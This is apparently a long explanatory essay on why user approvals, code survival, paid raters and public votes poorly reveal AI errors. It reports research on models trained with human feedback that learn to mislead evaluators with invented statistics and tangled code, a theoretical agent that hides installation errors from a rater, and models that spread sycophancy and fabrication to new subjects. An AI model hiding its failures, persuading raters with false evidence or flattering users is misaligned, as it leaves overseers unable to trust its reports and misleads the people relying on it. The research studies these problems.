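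Anthropic concludes that experienced users have stopped approving every step and instead let the agent work, stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible and fits the prediction that rational users relax as errors become rarer, but people who trusted Claude from the start may also have been more likely to stay for 750 sessions. Developers can learn something from an interruption because the user is reacting to something, and about a third of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction. They learn nothing about a particular action from its automatic approval, since the user granted that approval before the action existed.

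Manual approvals are only a little more informative. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Careful users might approve that many too if nearly all the commands were safe, so the company paid 1,053 testers to work on a coding task and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

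Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous, and users refuse 13.6% of the dangerous commands and 3% of commands overall. The chance that an approved command is dangerous is then about one in 1,120, only slightly lower than before approval. Testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts refused only about 5% of the dangerous commands, so their approval was almost no evidence that a command was safe.

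These testers risked less than most programmers do, because they worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. The decline over a session could reflect fatigue, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been those who clicked through fastest. Anthropic published the figures to support its decision to replace most prompts with an automated check.

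Users are much more selective about plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude presents for approval. A bad plan can waste an hour of work, so people have a reason to read it. They may also reject a sound plan because they want something else. Either way, approving a plan is better evidence that the user read it than approving a command is.

AI developers may get the fewest approvals on the work that is hardest to judge. For agents that other companies have built on Anthropic's models, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex tasks. Approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. By mid-2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission prompts switched off, and since 14 August an automated check has been the default for new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans. In those sessions, the developer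 has to rely on interruptions, complaints and what happens to the work afterwards for feedback.

### What happens to the code later

Software projects keep a history of every change, so a developer can wait and see whether accepted code lasts, but the wait can be long. The performance test that Liu and colleagues describe lacked a constant for more than three weeks before a maintainer fixed it. Feedback on Composer's edits usually arrives within an hour of the suggestion, when a mistake like this would still look like a success.

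Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked the lines that people and AI agents added to 182 open-source projects over 13 months. The agents' lines underwent corrective changes, mostly bug fixes, at a 49% higher rate than the people's. Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of the agents' lines and 2.7% of the people's. Yet anyone who judged the code by survival alone would have preferred the agents' work, because 75.8% of their lines were unchanged at the end of the 13 months, compared with 65.6% of the people's. When Xia and Miller compared lines within the same project and allowed for the type of file, they found no significant difference in how soon the lines changed. The overall rates didn't show the gap in corrective changes because the agents' lines were less likely to change for other reasons, such as formatting and new releases.

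The study also found that in projects where more changes went in without review, agents' code needed more later changes relative to human code, by about 6% for each additional ten percentage points of unreviewed changes. This is a correlation, and together the six project characteristics that Xia and Miller examined explained only 6% of the variation between projects.

In *Will It Survive?*, a study of 215 projects, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) reached a more favourable result. When every contribution had equal weight, developers changed agents' lines of code at a 17% lower rate than human-written lines. Rahman and colleagues point out that code may remain because it works or because nobody has found its defects yet. If defects were surfacing late, bug fixes should make up a larger share of changes to agents' code than to human code. The shares were 35.6% and 32.5%, a difference too small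 to support that suspicion. The test counts only defects found by the end of 2025.

Estimates of how much code survives unchanged depend on how researchers count. Rahman and colleagues give the example of a project with 100 contributions. One adds 10,000 lines that somebody reformats a week later, and the other 99 each add ten lines that nobody touches. The share of code that has changed is 91% if counted by lines and 1% if counted by contributions. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), the same team ran 88 versions of the analysis and repeated the designs of five published studies. Changing a single choice was enough to alter each study's result. Xia and Miller's finding about bug fixes depended on the method of deciding why somebody had changed a line, so the 49% figure is uncertain. Survival is still inadequate as a measure of correctness, since both teams had to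 use other measures to assess whether the code was sound.

Reverting a change, which undoes all of it, is a clearer sign of dissatisfaction than editing it. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that developers reverted 1.1% of Claude Code's changes, 32% below the rate for human changes. This is evidence against the idea that agents' code is generally worse. But reverts are so rare that a company would need about 134,000 changes from each of two versions to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-tenth fall in that rate at the usual significance level, and would then have to wait for the reverts. A company that releases a new model every five hours can't use reverts to choose between releases, though they could reveal a problem months later.

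Automated scans can find some problems even if no user reports them. Liu and colleagues scanned 302,600 AI-written changes and found that 22.7% of the problems they tracked were still in the latest version of the code. Nearly nine in ten of all the problems they identified were "code smells", which make code harder to maintain but do not necessarily make it wrong. Many programmers may therefore have seen them and not minded.

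Even these later signals depend on the stakes. If an agent makes the same rounding error in a payroll system and in a script for splitting a holiday bill, an underpaid employee may complain and prompt a fix to the payroll system. The script may never run again, so its error will remain. A developer who rewarded code for surviving unchanged would therefore score the script higher.

Outside programming, a chatbot's developer often can't see what happens after a user copies a paragraph into a letter or reads an answer aloud, unless the user comes back and describes it, as some Claude users did when they regretted a message. Continued use, which Meta's team tried to predict for its chat characters, is a poor substitute for that information. The woman who found the error in the leaflet may stop asking the chatbot about medicines, while the man in the pub may return the next evening with another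 quiz question. Return visits would then make the six-gram answer look more successful with the man, whom it misled, than with the woman.

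## Are paid raters and public voters any better at catching errors?

Besides user behavior, developers have preference data from paid raters and public voters, who compare answers that a casual user would accept without thinking. But a rater who approves a wrong answer doesn't suffer the harm it might cause. Someone grading the six-gram answer has no fever and may have dozens more answers to grade that day.

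### What gives a rater a reason to check

For a paid rater, the loss L in the checking rule is the pay or future work lost through a wrong verdict. In an invented example, a rater earns 25 cents a minute, the employer secretly compares one verdict in 20 with a known answer, and each failure costs the rater $4. A wrong verdict then costs 20 cents on average. If the rater would be wrong one time in five without checking, and checking would prevent 60% of those mistakes, a check is worth 2.4 cents, or about six seconds' pay. If the employer tested every verdict, a check would be worth 48 cents, or nearly two minutes' pay.

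Public voters lose nothing by voting for a wrong answer. But they usually wrote the question, so they know what they wanted from it, while a paid rater has to guess.

Employers can also improve the work with clear instructions, expert raters and second opinions, but thorough checking is expensive. For *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), three annotators read each answer, inspected the evidence, and recorded the web page and passage behind their verdict on each claim. This cost about $7.50 per claim. When two more annotators judged 50 of the claims from the recorded passages, all the sets of labels agreed on 94% of them. At $7.50 per claim, comparing two answers with ten claims each would cost $150, and 100,000 such comparisons would cost $15 million.

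Less thorough checking misses many errors, even when annotators are looking for them. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) rechecked 500 summaries that the annotators of an earlier dataset had labelled factually consistent. A language model suggested possible errors, and people then confirmed or rejected them. This process found inconsistencies in 128 summaries.

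Similar help improves preference labels. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), people working without AI tools agreed with a trusted set of labels 81% and 76% of the time in two comparisons. With a language model's help and retrieved examples, agreement rose to 93% and 84%. But those labels record which answer people preferred, so higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean the raters caught more false statements.

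### Persuasive errors under a time limit

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on human judgements, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), makes errors harder for raters to catch.

One task was reading comprehension. A model chose between two possible answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. With the story in front of them, 35 freelancers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. They earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. In the other task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. They could run it and write their own tests, and their pay also depended on their verdicts.

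Wen and colleagues trained the reading model in two ways, once with a reward model that had learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a public voting site, and once with a reward model that had learned from people's judgements of arguments on this task. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for the problem. They chose easy tests to imitate human evaluators, who had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

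| | Reading, trained on public votes | Reading, trained on task judgements | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in share of answers approved | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Wrong answers accepted, before training | 46.7% | 41.0% | 29.6% |
| Wrong answers accepted, after training | 70.2% | 65.1% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), which reproduces one of the results, reports that correctness fell by 1.8 points while approval rose by 9.4. The figures for wrong answers cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so they do not reflect a change in which questions it failed.

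The evaluators' catch rate fell from 53% to 30% in the first column and from 70% to 52% in the last. The selection model was initially based on the assumption that errors are equally easy to catch in both chatbots, and these results suggest how wrong that assumption can be. A developer who looked only at approval would have concluded that all three models had improved.

Evaluators recognised fewer of the errors after training, even though they checked about as much as before. They used their full three minutes on the reading task both before and after training. On the programs, they spent slightly longer after training (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Carelessness therefore does not explain the fall, and larger bonuses might not have helped much.

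The evaluators' comments show that before training, the reading model sometimes defended one answer and then drifted into defending the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more convincing. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up.

The trained programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code that passed simple tests. In one example, its program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests, and evaluators could easily find its mistake because the code was well organised.

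Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness. Those models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often.

### The failed replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll meant to build on this experiment but found serious faults in its code (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, 2026). On the reading task, the reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the story.

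The model in training received little of the story either. The code cut the text off at about 480 tokens (words or parts of words), while the stories averaged about 5,000. When Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, it rated the shortened text insufficient for 86% to 88% of the questions. A model in that position can do little better than guess. When they ran the original code, the trained model gave the same letter (A or B) for about 98% of the questions.

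They then repaired one of the three set-ups, the reading task with a reward model trained on general preferences. They gave the whole story to both the reward model and the model being trained, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the model give its reasons before its answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. Training on a general reward model improved accuracy when both models could see the evidence.

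To find out which repair mattered, Chandna and colleagues withheld the missing story text again but kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story explains most of the improvement. They tested for reward hacking by checking whether accuracy fell as the reward rose, and it did not. But this test would miss a model that became more persuasive while its accuracy stayed flat, which was also part of the original worry. Nobody showed the new models' answers to human evaluators, so it is unknown whether people would have caught more of their errors.

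The programming result is less in doubt. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have pushed the model towards dense code that was harder for evaluators to read. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the programming task, or the reading task with the other reward model.

According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen's team replied that it had limited the information deliberately, because human evaluation has similar limits. The team argued that real raters cannot read a long article for every answer they judge, and that many companies with less computing power than the leading laboratories also shorten text in training. It still regards the misleading behaviour as unintended, but accepts that people could define "unintended" differently.

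The reply describes many raters fairly, since a reward model that has not seen the story is much like someone who grades the paracetamol answer without opening a leaflet. But the paper presented its method as standard practice and did not mention these restrictions. Truncating the text given to the model itself is harder to defend, because the model could then no longer earn the reward by being right. The experiment is good evidence that people who try hard, with the source in front of them, can still be poor at catching errors from a model trained to please a judge who cannot check its answers. It is weak evidence that ordinary training on raters' judgements produces such a model.

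Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval can reward misleading people, and that this has happened in released products. They note that those cases involved feedback from users, which they consider importantly different from annotators' judgements in standard training. They do not explain the difference, but one may be that annotators have no stake in the exchanges they read, unlike the man in the pub, who wanted to win an argument. Annotators may therefore be less drawn to agreeable answers without being any better at noticing wrong ones. Developers can also give annotators sources, instructions and more time, which is hard to do with users.

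### When a rater sees only part of what happened

The faults in that experiment do not affect the theoretical argument, which Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out mathematically. They consider a rater who sees only part of what an AI did. From an observation o, such as a log file, the rater forms a belief B(s | o) about how likely each possible course of events s is. If G(s) is the true value of those events, the rater judges the observation by its average value under that belief:

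apparent value = Σ B(s | o) × G(s).

Standard training assumes that the rater saw everything. It therefore learns the apparent value and rewards whatever looks best.

Their example is an AI agent that must install software and can add a command that hides error messages. Suppose, for illustration, that a successful installation is worth 6 points, a failure with a visible error −5, a failure with a hidden error −6, and not trying 0. Half of all attempts succeed. A success looks the same in the log whether or not the agent added the command. If the log shows neither a success nor an error, the rater cannot tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried.

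| What the agent does | True value | Apparent value if the rater thinks half of silent logs hide a failure | Apparent value if the rater thinks 90% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries, leaving errors visible | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tries, hiding errors | 0 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Does not try | 0 | −3.0 | −5.4 |

A rater who thinks half of silent logs hide a failure scores a silent log at −3 and a visible error at −5, so training on this rater's judgements teaches the agent to hide its errors. With these numbers, a rater would score a visible error higher only if they thought more than 83% of silent logs hid a failure.

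Suspicion can also distort training. If only one attempt in ten succeeded, an attempt with visible errors would be worth −3.9 on average, so the agent should not try. But the 90% sceptic values a silent log at −5.4, so the attempt looks better than doing nothing. Training would then teach the agent to make attempts that usually fail, because doing nothing would look like hiding something.

Lang and colleagues identify two problems. In deceptive inflation, the AI gains approval by increasing how much raters overestimate its work. In overjustification, the AI gives up real value to stop raters from underestimating its work. The researchers prove that when each course of events always produces the same observation, behaviour that looks best to raters but isn't must involve at least one of these problems, compared with behaviour that is best but doesn't look it.

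The gap between a behaviour's apparent value and its true value equals raters' average overestimate minus their average underestimate. Switching from the truly best behaviour to the best-looking one widens this gap, because it raises apparent value and lowers true value. Raters must therefore be overestimating more, underestimating less, or both.

Lang and colleagues note that ChatGPT users can rate an answer without seeing the web pages the chatbot read. A rater who could open those pages but has no reason to is in much the same position. Deceptive inflation might then be a confident claim that leaves out a doubtful source, and overjustification might be a long display of reasoning the reader did not need.

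The theory assumes a single rater with known beliefs and stable values, and the experiments use simulated raters in very small problems. It also assumes, generously, that raters weigh what they see sensibly. Raters who also knew exactly how the AI behaved and reasoned perfectly about it could give accurate feedback on average without seeing anything, but real raters know far less.

Training that correctly accounts for what the rater can see found the best behaviour in three of the four simulations in which ordinary training failed. In the fourth, the ratings did not contain enough information. A successful installation looks the same to the rater whether or not the agent was set to hide errors, so developers cannot tell from the ratings how the rater values each of the two cases.

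### What wins a public vote

Votes on public sites are the most direct evidence of how much accuracy matters to people who lose nothing if they judge wrongly and whose verdicts nobody checks. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) uses 128,317 comparisons from Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), made in mid-2024 and mid-2025. A language model scored every answer for accuracy from 0 to 10, and the researchers estimated how that score affected votes, holding style and the model behind the answer constant.

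Accuracy mattered more than any other feature, but mostly at the bottom of the scale. An average voter almost never chose an answer that scored 0 for accuracy, and preferred one that scored 7 to one that scored 3 73% of the time. A perfect answer beat one that scored 7 only 57% of the time, while an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival won 60% of the time. In this model, about three-quarters of a standard deviation of extra length makes up for falling from a perfect score to 7.

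This is roughly what we would expect if voters notice gross errors and miss subtle ones, but there are other explanations. Some voters may have noticed a small mistake and not minded it. The scores are also uncertain, since a second AI judge put only 81% of answers in the same broad band of low, middling or high accuracy. The first judge worked from the prompt and the answer, so it could have overlooked plausible errors for the same reason voters might. This makes the estimates least informative about plausible errors, which matter most here.

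Voters also differed greatly in how much they valued accuracy. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that 16% gave it no weight. Their model did not allow for voters who preferred inaccuracy. When they removed that restriction, the model fit the data equally well, with 10% of voters mildly preferring less accurate answers. Few people are likely to want errors for their own sake, so probably either these voters liked something that tends to accompany errors, or the judge had marked some good answers down.

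Citations provide a more specific test, because readers can open them. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected more than 12,000 votes on chatbots that search the web. In about 800 conversations, they used a language model to check whether each cited page supported the claim beside it. A response with one standard deviation more supporting citations than its rival had about a 57% chance of winning. The figure was almost the same for irrelevant citations (the coefficients were 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

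If voters had been opening the links, irrelevant citations would probably have helped much less than supporting ones. The result fits the evidence that people seldom open sources and are somewhat reassured by seeing them. But it is only a correlation, and answers with many loosely related links may also have covered more material. Miroyan and colleagues describe some of the irrelevant pages as related to the subject, so a voter interested in further reading could reasonably have valued them.

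Another result from the same study is more favourable to voters. The researchers compared two versions of one Google model on the ordinary chat site, one with web access and one without, and hid the citations. Voters preferred the version with web access for factual questions. With no links to influence them, they may have recognised better answers. But search-based answers also tend to contain more exact dates, names and figures, which can impress a reader who has not checked them.

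In a small check of 100 votes, three experts agreed with the original voter 68% of the time, excluding ties. Guessing would have given 50%, so the votes were not random, though an expert cannot know everything the voter wanted from an answer.

### Bold text and confident wording

Arena has long recognised that presentation affects its rankings. In August 2024, LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran the site, introduced a ranking that adjusts for answer length, headings, bold text and lists. Arena reported that two smaller models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, dropped below most of the leading models after the adjustment, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. In *RSI Arena* (2026), the longer answer won 72% of 999 decisive votes, although ratings also rose with the models' progress on benchmarks.

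The most detailed analysis of formatting comes from the French government's voting site. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) examined about 137,000 votes and found that a one-standard-deviation advantage in bold text went with 19% higher odds of winning, equivalent to a 54% chance of winning an otherwise even contest. The increase was 30% when people voted after a single question, but 7% after a longer conversation. Perhaps people who have read more of a chatbot's answers rely less on their appearance. Zilinskas and colleagues caution that users decide whether to continue, so the two groups of conversations may differ in other ways.

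Voters showed no sign of being less influenced by presentation on serious subjects. The increase was 36% for health and 44% for law, compared with 22% across all subjects using the same method, though estimates for single subjects are rough. A person asking about a medicine had nothing at stake in the vote, even if the answer mattered a lot to them.

Voters may have good reason to prefer bold text, since clear structure can make a good answer easier to use. Zilinskas and colleagues tested this by comparing the rankings, before and after adjusting for formatting, with benchmarks that don't depend on votes. If formatting had led voters to favour weaker models, the adjustment should have brought the rankings closer to the benchmarks. But the correlation with one broad index of capability fell from 0.72 to 0.70, a change small enough to be chance. Style clearly influences votes, but it remains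 unclear how much of that influence comes from voters mistaking good presentation for accuracy.

An early experiment suggested that confident wording poses a similar problem, even when paid raters are looking for errors. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) varied the assertiveness of generated answers and found that it distorted annotators' labelling of errors. Annotators also preferred the more assertive answers, and factual errors and inconsistency had too little effect on overall preference scores. The researchers suggested that trained annotators with incentives to be accurate could reduce the problem.

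In the Arena votes that Fradkin and colleagues analysed, assertive wording slightly lowered an answer's chances of winning on average, and so did tentative wording. Tastes varied widely, and the estimates imply that a little under half of voters favoured an assertive answer over an otherwise identical one. Voters may have grown used to chatbots that sound sure of everything, or confidence may matter less when both answers have it. But the study measured which answer people liked, not whether they noticed its errors, so an assertive tone could still hide mistakes from people who do not enjoy it.

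## Does the distortion matter if users do not mind the errors?

A user is right not to check an answer when checking would be more trouble than an error. Developers who learn from millions of such users should end up with a chatbot that suits those users. An outsider who objects to the chatbot's errors therefore seems to be objecting to other people's preferences.

The earlier comparison of models A and B shows how strong this argument is. B makes 15 more errors per hundred answers than A, but it is warmer and more confident. Suppose B's manner is worth a penny an answer to casual users, and each wrong answer they accept costs them 2 pence. The extra errors then cost them about 0.3 pence an answer, so they are better off with B by about 0.7 pence an answer, and B's higher ratings correctly reflect their interests. A developer who released A anyway would be giving these users a duller chatbot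 for the sake of accuracy they value less than B's manner.

In much chatbot use, factual errors either matter little or are easy for the user to catch. Truth hardly matters in a bedtime story, and a programmer who asks for help with a bug can run the corrected code, so developers have good reason to trust users' ratings in both cases.

### Many small losses

Small errors add up across users, but so does the effort of checking for them. If 100,000 people receive the same wrong quiz answer and each loses 2 pence, they lose £2,000 between them. If each check takes 20 pence worth of time, they would use £20,000 worth of time to save £2,000, so they are right not to check.

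But the developer needs to check the answer only once. If one answer in twenty is wrong and a careful check costs £10, finding each error costs about £200. An error that reaches 1,000 people loses them only £20 in total, so it isn't worth finding at that price. The check breaks even for answers that reach 10,000 people and is good value for those that reach 100,000. The objection therefore shows only that users shouldn't do the checking, since an error can be too small for any user to check and still be worth the developer's money to fix.

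Errors can also do more harm together than separately. If enough people repeat "six grams" online, web searches will start to confirm it, and checking will become less reliable for people with a serious reason to check. This is plausible for popular questions but hard to measure.

### When users never learn what an error cost

The objection also assumes that users know roughly what they stand to lose. Economists classify goods by when buyers can judge their quality. People can judge clothes before buying them and wine after drinking it. In *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, Darby and Karni (1973) added credence goods, which buyers cannot judge even after normal use. Their example is the removal of an appendix, which helps only if the appendix was diseased. The patient cannot tell whether it was without further costly information.

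Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, distinguish two ways economists use the term "credence good". In the first, buyers don't know what they need. A car owner can tell that the car runs again, but not whether it needed all the new parts. In the second, buyers know what they want but can't tell whether they got it, as with organic food. An unchecked factual answer is the second kind. The man in the pub wanted the correct limit but couldn't tell that "six grams" was wrong, and he used it to win an argument that he would have lost with the correct figure.

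He may also be wrong that the stakes are low. Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that he will act on "six grams" when he is ill, and that he values the harm at £20,000, as the woman with the fever did. That adds £20 to the 50 pence of pride he thought he was risking. Checking a leaflet is then worth 92 pence to him instead of about 2 pence, and it takes only 20 pence worth of his time. He should check even if the chance is one in 5,000. His thumbs-up is sincere, but it is poor evidence that the answer served him well.

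Competition may not solve the problem, even though users could switch to a more accurate chatbot. Dulleck and colleagues tested competition and other remedies in an experiment with 936 people, who acted as sellers and customers in a market for repairs or treatments. Requiring sellers to provide adequate quality made the market much more efficient. Letting customers recognise sellers they had dealt with before made little difference. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but without the quality requirement it did not make the market more efficient, because sellers often provided too little. These customers could tell from their earnings whether the seller had solved their problem, while someone who doesn't check a chatbot's answer doesn't find out whether it was right. However, the sellers chose poor quality knowingly, whereas a chatbot developer doesn't decide which answers to get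 wrong.

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with AI in *When Life Gives You AI*. Their 330 participants each made 30 decisions about whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan, or whether a hotel review was genuine. Each time, they could decide for themselves or hand the decision to one of ten simulated AIs. Good AIs were right 90% of the time and poor ones 15%. The researchers expected people to be right about 55% of the time on their own. Three, six or nine of the ten AIs were poor, and participants did not know how many. The AIs changed after every decision, so nobody could find a good one and stay with it.

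Some participants saw only the AIs' names. Others saw an accuracy score, but a third of the poor AIs had a high score too. The table compares how much the score could have helped, calculated from the experiment's settings, with how much it did.

| Poor AIs out of ten | Chance that a randomly chosen AI is right | Chance that an AI with a high score is right | Extra correct decisions per ten when people saw scores |
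|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 0.8 |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 0.3 (could be chance) |

Participants learned after every decision whether it was correct, but those who saw only names barely adjusted how often they used the AIs. They overestimated the number of poor AIs when most were good and underestimated it when most were poor, and these beliefs hardly improved over the session. Seeing the scores did not change how often people used an AI, but it helped them choose better ones.

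A last group had one good AI and nine poor ones, and could see which was good. They handed over only 57.7% of their decisions and lost about a fifth of what they could have earned. People therefore used AI too much in some cases and too little in others, so their use of an AI was a poor guide to its value to them. Someone who uses the same chatbot every day has a better chance than these participants to learn how good it is, but seldom finds out whether an answer was right.

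Seeing the correct answers seems to help people most when an algorithm gives bad advice. In *Advised by an Algorithm*, Biermann, Horton and Walter (2025) asked people to estimate the number of dots in a picture, with advice from an algorithm that guessed too low. In the part of the study that compared kinds of help, 1,263 participants took part, and showing them the true number after each of 16 rounds improved their estimates. Explaining how the algorithm worked made them follow it less but did not make them more accurate.

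### Losses that fall on other people

Users can reasonably decide which risks to take with their own time and money, but errors can also harm people who haven't agreed to the risk. A man who asks an AI a question in a pub may read the answer aloud to people who remember it. A lawyer's client can lose a case over an invented citation. If a user bears only a tenth of the loss from an error, the total loss has to be ten times as large before checking is worthwhile for that user as it would if they bore all of it.

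The law can make someone else's loss matter to a developer or user by holding them liable for it. In *Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules*, Obidzinski and Oytana (2024) ask how developers and users should share liability when users may be inattentive. In their model, an AI such as a self-driving system handles some situations alone, and the user has to step in for the rest. Users who have to step in less often pay less attention, so they do more harm when they do step in. Only some users realise this about themselves.

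In a worked example, stepping in takes effort worth 40, and the other figures are as follows.

| System | How often the user steps in | Harm each time | Development cost | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Always | 10 | 0 | 50 |
| Less autonomous | 60% | 20 | 5 | 41 |
| More autonomous | 20% | 30 | 25 | 39 |

A quarter of users ignore their own inattention, so they will pay only for the effort the system saves them. To sell to everybody, the developer can charge at most 16 for the less autonomous system and 32 for the more autonomous one. If users are liable for all the harm, the developer earns 11 from the less autonomous system and 7 from the more autonomous one, so it builds the less autonomous system, which is worse for society. If the developer is liable for all the harm, these profits become −1 and 1, so it builds the more autonomous system.

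But the developer can also raise its price and sell only to the users who know their limits, who will pay more because the developer now covers the harm. Obidzinski and Oytana note that this would raise the profit on the more autonomous system from 1 to 2. By the same arithmetic, selling the less autonomous system to those users would earn 5.5, the highest profit of any option. In this example, making the developer fully liable would therefore raise the total cost to society from 41, when users are liable, to 44.5, because a quarter of people would have no system at all.

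Obidzinski and Oytana find that users should bear all the liability when they can choose to be more attentive and all of them know their limits. Users then take more care, and the developer still has a reason to improve the system because informed buyers pay less for a harmful one. This doesn't work for people who are unaware of the risk, such as the man in the pub.

The model fits cars better than chatbots. It assumes that harm happens only when the user steps in, but a chatbot's wrong answer usually does harm because the user fails to catch it. The model also assumes a single seller. Still, a developer that had to pay for the harm would have a reason to look for errors that never appear in its ratings.

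### One model for casual and serious use

Casual users also influence the answers that other people receive. Suppose everyone values Model B's manner at a penny an answer, 10% of questions are high-stakes, and the catch rates are the same as before (48% and 4%). B then makes users worse off overall if accepting a wrong high-stakes answer costs them more than about 95 pence on average. The woman with the fever stood to lose far more than that, but B would still win the A/B test.

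This is the strongest reply to the objection, but it holds only if habits rewarded in casual use carry over to serious use. A model might instead learn to answer questions about medicines more carefully than quiz questions. Developers can at least check for this, as OpenAI does when it reports accuracy on high-stakes prompts separately.

Some errors that users tolerate at low stakes seem to spread easily to tasks where mistakes could be dangerous. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five language models to respond more warmly, then tested them on such tasks. The models' error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, and the errors included false facts and bad medical advice. The warmer models were also more likely to agree with users' false beliefs, especially when the user sounded sad. But the researchers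 trained for warmth directly, and training on casual users' ratings might produce a milder change.

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, measured how far such habits spread. They trained five open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on sycophantic answers about law or medicine and tested them on finance, security and sport. The rates in the two kinds of subject followed a simple rule:

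Φ⁻¹(rate in a new subject) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate in the training subject).

Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the normal bell curve. For sycophancy, α was close to zero and β close to one, so the models flattered users about as often in new subjects as in the one they were trained on. Unsafe advice spread less, and training only the last few layers of a model limited its spread further but made little difference to sycophancy.

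Fabrication can also spread from one subject to others. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026), models trained to fabricate answers in one subject also confidently made up answers about health, careers and car maintenance.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) gives some reason for optimism. It describes 12 models trained on reckless medical advice, seven of which became less truthful on a general test. The decline came late in training, and stopping earlier would have avoided it in most cases. But all 12 models also showed more broadly harmful behaviour, and stopping early did not prevent this without losing much of what the models had learned.

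In all these experiments, researchers gave the models examples of the habit they were studying. Feedback from users is weaker and more mixed, and developers combine it with training that rewards accuracy. Researchers also don't know why the effects of narrow training spread. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes several competing explanations, which no one has tested against each other under the same conditions. The paper also compares eight models trained on 13 sets of examples and finds that models with similar overall scores could misbehave in very different ways. A developer who tracked only one overall score could therefore miss an increase in false statements.

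### Can a model tell who has something to lose?

Models can learn to treat users differently. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) extended the earlier experiments with simulated user feedback in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*. They trained 11 models on simulated users, half of whom rewarded short-sighted or agreeable answers. In one example, an aspiring fashion model wanted approval for taking up smoking to stay thin, and the chatbot told her to go for it. When a cautious new parent asked about smoking to relieve stress, the chatbot suggested safer ways to relax.

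Larger models treated the two groups of users more differently than smaller models did in the two tasks where they had to infer the kind of user from a message's style, but less differently in the third, where the prompt described the user's character. The tasks differed in other ways too, so how easily the models could recognize the user may not be the only reason.

This weakens the argument that habits learned from casual use must affect every user. But these models treated users differently according to what they would reward, regardless of how much they stood to lose. The aspiring fashion model, for example, got the worse answer even though she was risking her health.

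Telling a model the stakes directly hasn't worked reliably either. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, gave 11 leading models of the time questions in maths, medicine and science. A right answer earned one point, a wrong one lost λ points, and "I don't know" scored zero. Answering is then worthwhile only if the chance of being right exceeds

λ / (1 + λ),

which is 99% when λ is 100. A model that is right 90% of the time and always answers would lose an average of 9.1 points per question at that penalty. The models still typically declined less than 1% of questions, whatever the penalty, and got more than 10% wrong.

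Training with penalties worked better. In maths, it reduced a small model's wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75%, although the model then declined to answer about a third of the problems. But Mohamadi and colleagues had to train a separate version for each penalty. When they trained one version to adjust to whatever penalty the prompt stated, it responded only weakly. A single chatbot that answers both casual and medical questions would need to make this adjustment.

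Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found much the same in 12 versions of small open models. Adding an instruction to reply with an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of questions they declined from 20% to 91%. With that instruction in place, raising the required confidence from 50% to 90% changed the share by less than one percentage point. Moon also cites a study by Kalai and colleagues in which four leading models declined more questions as the threshold rose, though at the higher thresholds they would have scored better by declining everything. Larger models may therefore adjust to stakes better than small ones, but they still don't do it well.

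Even a model that adjusted perfectly to the stakes would need some sign of what they were. The man in the pub and the woman with the fever typed the same words, so the only safe policy is to answer both with the care her question requires.

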